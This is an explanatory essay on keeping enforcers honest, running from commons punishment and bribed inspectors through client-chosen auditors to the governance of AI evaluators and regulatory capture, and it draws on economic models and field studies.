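In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom looked for mutual policing outside the laboratory by comparing villages that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations with others that had failed to. Where the sharing lasted, the people who watched for rule-breaking were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences.

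Many of these villages had made it very easy to watch for violations. Where Spanish farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line is already waiting, so he can notice if the one before him takes too long, and he has a reason to stop it because he loses water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who enforced the limit on grazing cows kept half of the fines.

The same change would solve the problem on the lake. A producer won't pay 1 to stop a dumper if he gets back only 0.08. But if 3 of the 8 units of harm fell on the plant next door, its owner would gain a net 2 by paying to stop the dumping. Ostrom adds that people who monitor others learn how well the rule is being kept, which makes them more willing to keep it too.

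Her evidence comes from case studies, which can't fully separate the effect of monitoring from that of trust or a stable population. It also comes mostly from places where a breach is easy to see. Neighbours would find it much harder to police producers with hidden pipes in deep water.

### Punishment can support almost any rule

An obvious remedy for second-order free riding is to punish those who fail to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined this remedy in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose the lake's producers all follow a rule to treat their waste, help fine anyone who doesn't, and help fine anyone who refuses to help. Treating waste costs 4, helping costs 1, and the fine is 10. A producer saves 4 by dumping his waste, or 1 by treating it but refusing to help, and is fined 10 either way. Nobody gains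 by deviating, so the arrangement is stable.

That calculation doesn't include the benefit of clean water. A rule requiring producers to repaint their boats every month, at a cost of 4 and with no benefit to anyone, would be just as stable. Boyd and Richerson's result therefore explains how a limit can last, but not why groups have useful limits instead of pointless or harmful ones. One common answer is that groups with useful rules outcompete or absorb the others, which again relies on selection between groups.

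The remedy also doesn't explain how punishment begins, since the first punisher faces everyone alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often punish free riders as a group. In their model, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only if enough others signal too. Each punisher loses less when they act together, so punishment can spread even if punishers are rare at first.

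Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, object that such models ignore what enforcers want. They propose that people enforce rules that benefit themselves, and that a society's rules reflect who is best able to enforce such rules. In one of their examples, a Cheyenne man took another's horse without asking. The chiefs settled the quarrel, banned borrowing without permission, and threatened to whip anyone who tried to keep a borrowed horse. That rule helped almost everybody. But they also cite an ethnographer who recorded 39 household rules of authority in Madagascar, most of which governed how children and wives must behave towards the father. One forbade a child to bring a case against his father, even if the father was wrong.

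If Singh and his colleagues are right, powerful people take on the burden of punishing, much as the stronger animals do in Frank's model, but they enforce the limits that suit them. A limit that protects everyone a little and no powerful person very much would still lack an enforcer. The evidence is mainly ethnographic examples, which show that rules that suit the powerful are common but not how often the powerful enforce rules for the general good.

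### Paying for punishment in advance

Groups can also fund punishment before anyone breaks the rule. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert, 2010) compares the two methods in a model where players may join a common project or stay out, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Peer punishers pay to punish each free rider they meet. Pool punishers pay into a fund beforehand, as the lake's producers do through their levy of 0.4 for the inspectorate.

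Peer punishment wins if nobody punishes second-order free riders, because peer punishers give up nothing when everyone behaves, but the pool wins if punishers also target those who don't contribute to punishment. Peer punishers can't recognise a second-order free rider until somebody breaks the rule, whereas anyone who hasn't paid a levy stands out at once. On a clean lake, a producer who would never confront a dumper looks like one who would. Such producers can become common without anyone noticing, and then the first dumper meets no resistance. Nature (2010) described this danger as prolonged cooperation eroding people's belief in the need for costly policing.

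Pool punishment is more stable than peer punishment but less efficient. The inspectorate costs 40 every year even if nobody has dumped in the lake for decades, whereas peer punishment costs nothing when there is nobody to punish. In a laboratory version of the game, people adopted pool punishment only if it also covered second-order free riders, as the model predicts, but peer punishment was more durable than expected.

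## How enforcers are kept honest

The costs calculated so far are based on the assumption that inspectors report what they find. But an inspector is what economists call an agent, someone who acts for another party (the principal) but has his own interests and information. Here the principal is the hundred producers acting together. When an inspector reports that a plant is clean, the producers can't tell whether it was or whether the owner paid him to say so.

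### What a bribe does to deterrence

A producer caught dumping faces a fine of 10, so he will pay the inspector up to 10 not to report him. An inspector who gets nothing for reporting him will accept any bribe. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, write the bribe as λf, where f is the fine and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the inspector's bargaining power. If the two have equal bargaining power, the bribe is 5. At 40 visits a year, a dumper then expects to lose 2 in bribes and gains 4 from dumping, so everyone dumps, even though the inspectors make every visit and overlook nothing. Restoring the limit takes 80 visits a year.

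Inspectors who demand larger bribes do less damage, because a large bribe deters dumping almost as well as the fine. If they can extract 9 from each dumper, 45 visits are enough.

An inspector can also demand money from innocent producers by threatening to frame them. Let θ be the chance that he can frame an innocent producer, as a fraction of the chance that he detects a guilty one. The threat of punishment then deters a producer only if

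(1 − θ) × p × λf ≥ g

With θ at 0.2 and bribes of 5, inspectors have to visit every plant every year, at a cost of 100. If θ is any higher, even that is not enough. In Polinsky and Shavell's own example, the fine is $10,000, the detection probability is 0.11, bribes are 70 per cent of the fine and θ is 0.3. Corruption lowers the largest gain that enforcement can deter from $1,100 to $539.

Raising the fine would also raise the bribe, but the fine on the lake can't go any higher because it already takes everything a producer owns. Corrupt bargains don't always involve cash, since inspectors may go easy on firms that pay the inspectors' fees or have influence over their agency.

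### Paying for reports

The producers could pay an inspector a reward for each breach he reports. With a reward of 6, he refuses any bribe below 6. If he and the violator bargain as equals, they settle on a bribe of 8, so 50 visits are enough. With a reward of 10, no bribe suits both sides, and 40 visits are enough again. The reward costs the producers little because hardly anyone dumps.

However, an inspector who earns 10 for each reported breach has a reason to invent some. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that higher rewards reduce bribery but increase framing and extortion, so the best reward balances these effects. They would impose the highest possible fines for bribery and framing but, in their basic model, none for extortion. If inspectors risk a fine for taking money to leave innocent people alone, some will frame those people instead, and the victims will pay the full fine for a breach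 they didn't commit.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modeled how a supervisor and a worker might collude against the owner who employs them. The worker knows whether conditions are easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of which they are, which he can hide but cannot forge. Suppose a worker in easy conditions can gain 6 by pretending that they are hard. To get full effort from him, the owner has to let him keep that 6 unless the supervisor proves that conditions are easy. The worker will therefore pay the supervisor up to 6 to hide the proof, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least 6 to reveal it.

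This need not cost the owner anything if the supervisor doesn't mind risk. If the supervisor finds proof half the time, the owner can cut the supervisor's basic wage by 3 and leave his average pay unchanged. But a supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for an income that depends on what he happens to find, and that compensation is the cost of preventing collusion. The owner can reduce it by demanding less work in hard conditions and paying less for it. The worker then has less to gain by pretending that conditions are hard, but the owner loses some output. Tirole showed that the owner can do no better by tolerating side deals than by offering contracts that make them pointless.

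Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, went further and proposed letting private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines. Suppose anyone may inspect a plant at a cost of 1 and keep the fine of 10 if it is dumping. If nobody dumps, the inspectors earn nothing and leave, and dumping returns. The system is in equilibrium when ten plants dump and inspectors make 40 visits a year. A random visit then earns 1 on average, which just covers its cost, and producers gain nothing by switching. The visits cost 40 and the ten breaches cause a net loss of 40, so the scheme costs twice as much as honest public inspection. William Landes and Richard Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

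### Making the job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler also had a remedy for salaried inspectors, which is to pay them so well that they won't risk their jobs. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the condition. If V is how much more the job is worth than the inspector's next best option, b is the bribe, and q is the chance that someone exposes him, he stays honest when

V ≥ b/q

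The largest bribe a producer would pay is 10. If an inspector who takes it has a 0.1 chance of being exposed and losing the job, the job has to be worth 100 more than the alternative to deter him. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permanent pay premium of 10 a year is worth 100. Premiums for four inspectors would cost 40 a year, as much as the visits.

The premium has to be larger if an inspector can take many bribes while facing only one chance of exposure. An inspector who sells silence to ten plants in a single scheme can collect up to 100, so his job would have to be worth 1,000.

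The premium itself only moves money from producers to inspectors. But people will compete for a job worth 100 more than any other they could get, and they may use up resources worth nearly that much by gaining extra qualifications or courting whoever makes the appointments. An entry bond prevents this. Each new inspector deposits 100, and the producers invest it at 10 per cent, pay him the 10 a year it earns, and return the deposit if he retires with a clean record. The premium then costs the producers nothing, and candidates have no reason to waste effort on getting the job.

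One obstacle is that few candidates have 100 to deposit, since a producer's pumps and boats are worth only 10. Myerson emphasises another, which is that whoever holds the bond profits by convicting honest officials and selling their posts again. On the lake, each false conviction would bring in 100, a quarter of the limit's yearly value. An inspector who expects this will not pay the bond, or will take bribes while he can.

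A bond can also fail because nobody takes it away from dishonest officials. Police pensions in New Jersey resemble bonds, since officers must serve honourably to receive them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, 2026) reports that a weakness in the retirement process allowed 21 members of the police and firefighters' pension system to evade timely reviews of their service. It also found that some of the pension board's decisions seemed inconsistent or illogical even when the board had a member's full disciplinary history.

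### Who exposes the inspector?

High pay, bonds and rewards only work if somebody finds out what the inspector did, and that person can take bribes too. Hurwicz traces the problem to two ancient writers who disagreed about it. Juvenal mocked husbands who put their wives under guard, because the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says the city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

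If Juvenal is right, every guardian needs another, and Hurwicz notes that an endless supply is not usually available. He thinks many rules nevertheless work tolerably well in practice. Some need no guardian, such as a car park rule enforced by spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Others rely on what he calls intervenors, people who can discipline lower guardians and who object to corruption on ethical grounds. Plato assumed that all guardians were like this. Hurwicz believes that such people are rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers.

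Self-interest can also stop the regress. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. In elected governments, he adds, voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption below them. But a voter who spends a week studying the inspectorate's accounts does all the work and gets a tiny share of the benefit, like a producer who confronts a dumper.

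### Tiers that get cheaper

Even an endless chain of guards can have a finite cost. Suppose auditors recheck a fifth of the inspectors' visits, a higher tier rechecks a fifth of the auditors' work, and so on. The total is

40 + 8 + 1.6 + 0.32 + … = 40/(1 − 1/5) = 50

Guarding all the guards would therefore add only a quarter to the cost of inspection. If each tier cost four-fifths as much as the one below, the total would be 200. If each tier cost the same as the one below, the total would grow without limit as tiers were added.

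But this sum leaves out pay, and the temptation to take bribes grows with each tier. An inspector with a job worth 100 will pay an auditor up to 100 to keep it. If the chance of exposing the auditor is also 0.1, the auditor's job has to be worth 1,000, and the job above that 10,000. Each tier has a fifth as many people as the one below but needs ten times the premium, so its bill for premiums is twice as large. If the chance of exposure is 0.5 throughout, the premium only doubles with each tier, and each tier's bill is smaller than the last. Four inspectors and everyone above them would then cost about 13 a year in premiums. The total bill stays finite only if the chance of exposure is greater than the ratio of each tier's staff to the staff below it.

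Myerson similarly expects that in governments where temptations are large and abuse is hard to detect, the people at the top will be a very well-rewarded elite. In practice the chain of enforcers also has to end with someone who has nobody above him, since the fourth tier on the lake would have less than one visit's worth of work a year.

### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz suggests arranging the chain of guards in a circle. With three guards, guard 1 protects the treasure and checks on guard 3, guard 2 checks on guard 1, and guard 3 checks on guard 2. On the lake, three inspectors could each recheck a fifth of another's visits. This would cost 8 a year, for a total of 48. The arrangement works if watching always produces honesty, but the three inspectors could also agree to take bribes and vouch for one another.

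A circle of guards also takes more watching than it seems to. To judge whether guard 2 was right to accuse guard 1, guard 3 has to know what guard 1 did. Myerson therefore argues that the members of such a group have to hear accusations together, as a court. If they convict someone unfairly, the others stop trusting the group to reward them and begin to abuse their own positions, and the fear of this protects each member from unfair conviction.

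His main example is a ruler who appoints governors. The ruler can't see whether a governor is corrupt, only whether a crisis occurs in the province. Crises come at a rate α if the governor behaves and at a higher rate β if he doesn't, and corruption earns him γ a year. To make honesty worthwhile, each crisis has to cost the governor

τ = γ/(β − α)

in expected future rewards. Suppose corruption earns 6 a year and raises the rate of crises from one every ten years to four. The penalty is then 6/0.3, or 20.

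A governor can also rebel. Suppose rebelling is worth 50 to him. The ruler must then always owe him at least 70 before a crisis, so that deducting the penalty of 20 doesn't push him into revolt. If the ruler owes him 80, the deduction would leave only 60, which is less than he must be owed before another crisis. The best policy is to choose at random, reinstating him with a credit of 70 six times in seven and otherwise dismissing him with nothing. On average he still loses 20. But the ruler would rather dismiss him every time and sell the post again, so other high officials need to witness the trial. Myerson thinks this explains why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils.

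The arrangement keeps officials loyal to one another and to their ruler, but that doesn't ensure they enforce a limit on competition. Myerson assumes that in a competitive world a faction won't hold power for long unless its members act together to defend it. If he is right, selection among ruling groups favours cohesion, even in an inspectorate that taxes the producers heavily and lets its friends dump.

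### Expectations

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. Some game theorists say that such a situation enforces itself, but Hurwicz disagrees because the analysis usually covers only the moves that the rules allow. An inspector may gain by taking a bribe even if he has nothing to gain from any legal change in how he works.

Hurwicz considered a strict definition of successful enforcement, under which breaking the rules is worse than some legal choice no matter what other people do. He thought this too demanding, because even a normally law-abiding person may not benefit from obeying when everyone else cheats. Myerson proposes a weaker test, which requires only that each person's best choice is to obey the rules if everyone else does. The economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull had called a set of strategies with this property a curb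 set, short for "closed under rational behaviour". The test covers the guards too, so no outermost guard is needed.

Suppose an inspector's job is worth 100 more to him than the alternative, and each colleague has a 0.2 chance of noticing any bribe he takes. If a share h of his colleagues would report it, he expects to lose 0.2 × h × 100, or 20h. A bribe of 10 is worth refusing only if at least half of them would report him. Suppose also that inspectors report bribes if they expect their colleagues to be honest, because they could lose their own jobs for covering up. The same people with the same pay can then form an honest inspectorate or a corrupt one, depending on what each expects of the others. The car park with one attendant had two stable states for much the same reason.

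Myerson applies the idea to constitutions. Anyone could write a rival constitution, but officials would punish them for acting on it, because each official expects the others to uphold the existing one. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Basu similarly argues that a law has no effect until it changes what people, including police and judges, expect of one another.

This is the only one of the three ways to end the regress that needs neither an incorruptible guard nor an endless supply of guards. But it predicts little, since it is consistent with both honest and corrupt inspectorates, and it doesn't explain how one becomes the other. A temporary increase in outside auditing might work, as extra attendants did in the car park, if it lasted long enough to change what inspectors expect.

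### An experiment on village roads

If auditors are as corruptible as the officials they check, more audits may only change how the stolen money is shared. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. The officials in charge were spending money rather than enforcing a limit, but their honesty was just as hard for villagers to check.

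Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. Once the roads were built, engineers dug samples from them and surveyed prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost. In villages without the guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one way of analysing the data reduces it to about 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

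The auditors came from an agency that people often considered corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. But engineers tended to find less money missing in villages where the auditors had rated the paperwork more highly, so the auditors can't all have been selling good reports. Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimates that each audit produced a net social benefit of about $245, including better roads and other effects.

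Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures or missing documents, which seldom prove theft. Officials facing an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that audits there would reduce it to about 6 per cent. This supports Hurwicz's view that voters can act as guardians, at least when someone tells them what the officials did.

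Olken also tried to get villagers to do more of the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance at meetings about the accounts by about 40 per cent. This reduced theft from wages, which workers had a personal reason to prevent. It did not reduce theft of materials, which harmed everyone a little, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because when neighbourhood heads did so, they gave the forms to villagers who favoured the project.

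Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that the villagers' efforts had worked better than the averages suggest. Where an audit was not certain, the invitations and forms reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points, about as much as an audit did, at roughly a third of the cost. Where villagers knew that auditors were coming, the reduction was close to zero. Fewer people there attended the meetings or raised problems, perhaps because they thought their own contribution would no longer matter. The sample is small for these comparisons, but if the finding holds, adding professional auditors can weaken the unpaid monitoring a community already does.

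## Enforcers chosen and paid by those they police

The auditors in Olken's villages worked for the government, and the officials they checked could not choose them. In many markets, however, the people or firms being inspected hire the inspector. Companies choose the accountants who audit them, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debts, and drivers pick the garage that tests their car's emissions. Such an enforcer can go easy on a client without being bribed, just to keep earning the ordinary fee.

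### The argument from client choice

Suppose the hundred producers close their inspectorate and require each plant to hire a private inspection firm instead. The argument that this will fail has three premises:

- producers can switch firms whenever they like;
- each producer prefers a lenient firm;
- nobody else can tell a strict firm's report from a lenient one's.

If all three are true, clients move from strict firms to lenient ones. Suppose every firm makes enough surprise visits to find a given dumper with a probability of 0.4. A strict firm reports every breach it finds, so its clients expect to lose 4 by dumping. They would gain only 4, so they obey. A lenient firm reports only half the breaches it finds, so its clients expect to lose 2. They dump and come out 2 ahead on average. A producer would therefore leave the strict firm even if the lenient one charged 1 more.

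A producer who switches to a lenient inspector gains 2, while the others lose 8. Hiring a lenient inspector therefore benefits each producer but leaves all of them worse off if they all do it, so producers who want a clean lake need a limit on that too.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, so each premise suggests a remedy. If somebody else assigns the inspectors, producers can't switch between them. Producers may want a strict inspector if their own customers insist on one. If engineers recheck a sample of the reports, outsiders can see which inspection firms are strict.

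### Emissions tests in New York

Private garages in New York State test cars at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so they can't compete on price. They earn little from a test compared with the repair work a loyal customer brings. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

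Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a garage raised its pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, this means that a garage with one more rival passes roughly one more in every hundred cars that should fail.

Several comparisons suggest that garages with rivals nearby pass more cars because they are lenient, rather than because they learn to do better repairs. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Rivals made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages, and almost none for cars built from 2001 onwards. A mechanic can pass a faulty car by erasing the fault codes in its computer, which is easier with older cars because the rules let them take the test with two of the computer's self-checks incomplete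 instead of one.

The effect of each rival is small, but the comparison probably understates competitive pressure, because a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may have one a mile away. Leniency overall seems much more common than this effect alone would suggest. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. New York does police its garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

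Some of this pressure is selection in the narrow sense, since strict garages lose customers. Leniency seems to depend more on the garage than on the inspector, because inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new workplace. But garages also respond to their rivals, especially when they are new. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established garages. New garages have good reason to worry about losing customers, as about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

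### Taking away the choice

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm that they choose and pay. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed these rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to the plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

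Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke. Rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings under the old rules and about 5 per cent under the new ones.

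The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the practice of Gujarat's regulator, which keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest audit posed little risk to plants slightly above it.

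Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The reform therefore worked by changing incentives, not by replacing lax firms with scrupulous ones. Selection seems to have left firms that write whatever report pays, which is encouraging because selection could instead have left no honest firms for better rules to help.

The plants presumably wanted leniency as much as before but could no longer choose their auditors. Because the changes were tested together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks alone would have been a weak incentive, since an auditor who has to win the next contract still profits from a reputation for leniency. Higher fees alone would still have allowed side payments. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the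 bonus had its own effect. Honest audits cost almost twice as much as the old ones, not counting the rechecks, and a permanent scheme would have to raise that money from plants or taxpayers.

### When somebody wants strictness

Reputation might protect strict enforcers without any such reform. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, say they depend on it. They usually charged investors for ratings until the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share them. Since then, borrowers have usually paid. Borrowers want high ratings, but a rating is useful to them only if investors believe it.

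A credit rating agency risks its reputation when it inflates a borrower's rating, so a valuable reputation can keep it honest, just as a well-paid job can keep an inspector honest. If a new rival cuts the profits that a good reputation brings, the agency has less to lose, and inflating ratings may become profitable. Some theorists instead expect competition to make agencies more honest, because customers can leave a bad agency only if they have another to turn to.

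*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, a competitor to the two established rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of US corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. A rise of 14 percentage points in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade for between one in nine and one in five firms. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ratings where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

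Other researchers dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reports no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakens the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence is less clear than New York's, perhaps because borrowers can't escape a harsh rating by switching agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays.

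Competition seems to work better when the people who pay want accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that it improves the work of share analysts, whose pay comes indirectly from investors. Analysts also make short-term forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, whereas many corporate bonds run for ten or twenty years. Competition can help even where payment doesn't explain the difference. Insurers' ratings improved when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the one established agency.

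On the lake, producers would want strict inspectors if shops paid more for fish from plants with a trusted stamp, though the shops would have to know which stamps to trust. Liability could also discourage leniency. A lenient inspection is worth 2 a year to a producer, and his dumping does 8 of harm. If an inspection firm has to pay for that harm whenever it is discovered, its expected payment exceeds the value of leniency once the chance of discovery is above a quarter. But a firm with assets of 10 and ten dumping clients can't pay 80, so liability deters it much less.

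### Banks that choose their supervisor

Public agencies can also lose clients. An American bank can choose a federal or state charter, and its choice determines who supervises it. Supervisors are hard to compare because banks may pick the ones that suit them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) solved this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners must inspect in turn, every 12 or 18 months. Both sets of examiners grade a bank's soundness on the same scale.

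Federal and state examiners took turns examining the same banks. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by upgrading them more often. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal examiners. Bank failure rates were higher in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The rotation spared banks two examinations in the same year, but supervision was more lenient than when federal examiners did every examination.

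The comparison shows that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, but not that they were competing for banks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shortage of money and skilled staff and to concern for the local economy, since states became more lenient when local unemployment was high. They find no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs in the banks. However, the gap between state and federal examiners is related to where banks choose to open or move. A state that is lenient out of concern for local jobs may still attract banks that want leniency.

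### Licensed private regulators for AI

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose that governments require companies that build or use AI to buy the services of a private regulator of their choice. These regulators could impose requirements and collect fines, and would compete for clients under government oversight. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to lead regulators to invent better methods of regulation, some of which might use AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their work, also relies on competition between private bodies to discover new ways to govern.

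An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), answers the objection that regulators would compete by being lenient. To get and keep a licence, each regulator would have to show that its approach achieves outcomes the government has set, so regulators would compete on other things, such as price. Companies could still switch regulators and would still prefer lenient ones, but the government would see the results. The proposal therefore depends on how well the government can measure those results.

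That is difficult when the outcome is the absence of a rare disaster. Suppose a strict regulator leaves each client with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one leaves each client with a 1-in-100 chance. If both have ten clients, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one has a 60 per cent chance. The government would therefore learn little from a clean record. It would have to recheck the regulators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and that requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector. The scheme suits frequent, measurable harms better, because the government would soon notice poor regulators.

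### AI evaluators in late 2026

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, is more modest. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

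*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets these organisations take payment from the developers they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule would not have helped in New York, where a test cost the same whether the car passed or failed. A developer can still choose its evaluator and replace it for the next assessment. The agency must create procedures for withdrawing a designation, including for conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports. But the law doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of the assessments, so a lenient assessment could easily go unnoticed.

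No developer has to hire an evaluator, so the incentive to hire one depends largely on how useful a favourable report is. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that certification under an earlier version of the bill might give developers a defence in court. Such a certificate would be valuable even if everybody knew the evaluator was lenient. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case. A court can ask how thorough the evaluator was, which gives developers some reason to want a strict one.

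The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators would need no licence. Outside evaluators assess Anthropic's own models. Without licences, the government could not disqualify a lax evaluator by revoking one. Reputation and liability would have to do more to deter laxity, and both depend on somebody discovering it.

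Evaluators can depend on developers even when they charge no fee. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated an attack involving OpenAI's models, it used about $400,000 worth of access to a model from the same family. OpenAI provided this access free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on McNerney's website. A developer that can refuse access can put pressure on its evaluator, much as a client can by threatening to switch to another. A central fund like Gujarat's could pay for the computing, but evaluators would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

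## Capture, drift and survival of regulatory agencies

A public agency with its own budget can't lose clients by being strict, as a private auditor can, but it may still end up serving the firms it regulates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side with the railways more as it aged. Many writers have quoted the letter as proof that the railways had captured the ICC. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

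### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss use "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Bribes can do this, but capture often involves no crime. In the *Conclusion* to their book, they suggest that unspoken exchanges are more typical than bribes in the United States. For example, a firm may give money to a politician's campaign or hire officials who treated it well.

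Honest persuasion is harder to tell apart from capture. Suppose the lake's producers show the inspectors tests in which a type of waste did no harm, and the inspectors stop looking for it. The producers wanted this and profit from it, but if the tests were sound, nobody has lost anything. One check is whether the inspectors would have accepted the same tests from a stranger. James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators absorb an industry's outlook and sincerely believe they serve the public by doing what the industry wants. Inspectors who hear only from producers could fail the check without noticing.

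Regulation can also become laxer because voters want it to. If a town elects a council that promised fewer inspections, and the council changes the law, inspectors who then make fewer visits are doing their job. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the statutes in force, so that capture means serving the industry instead of carrying out the law. This definition works when an agency ignores the law, but not when the industry wrote the law, which was the case that most interested George Stigler.

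### Stigler and Peltzman on who wins

George Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers and found none, as ProMarket (2022) recounts. Stigler later argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, an agency may have worked for the industry from its first day. The paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

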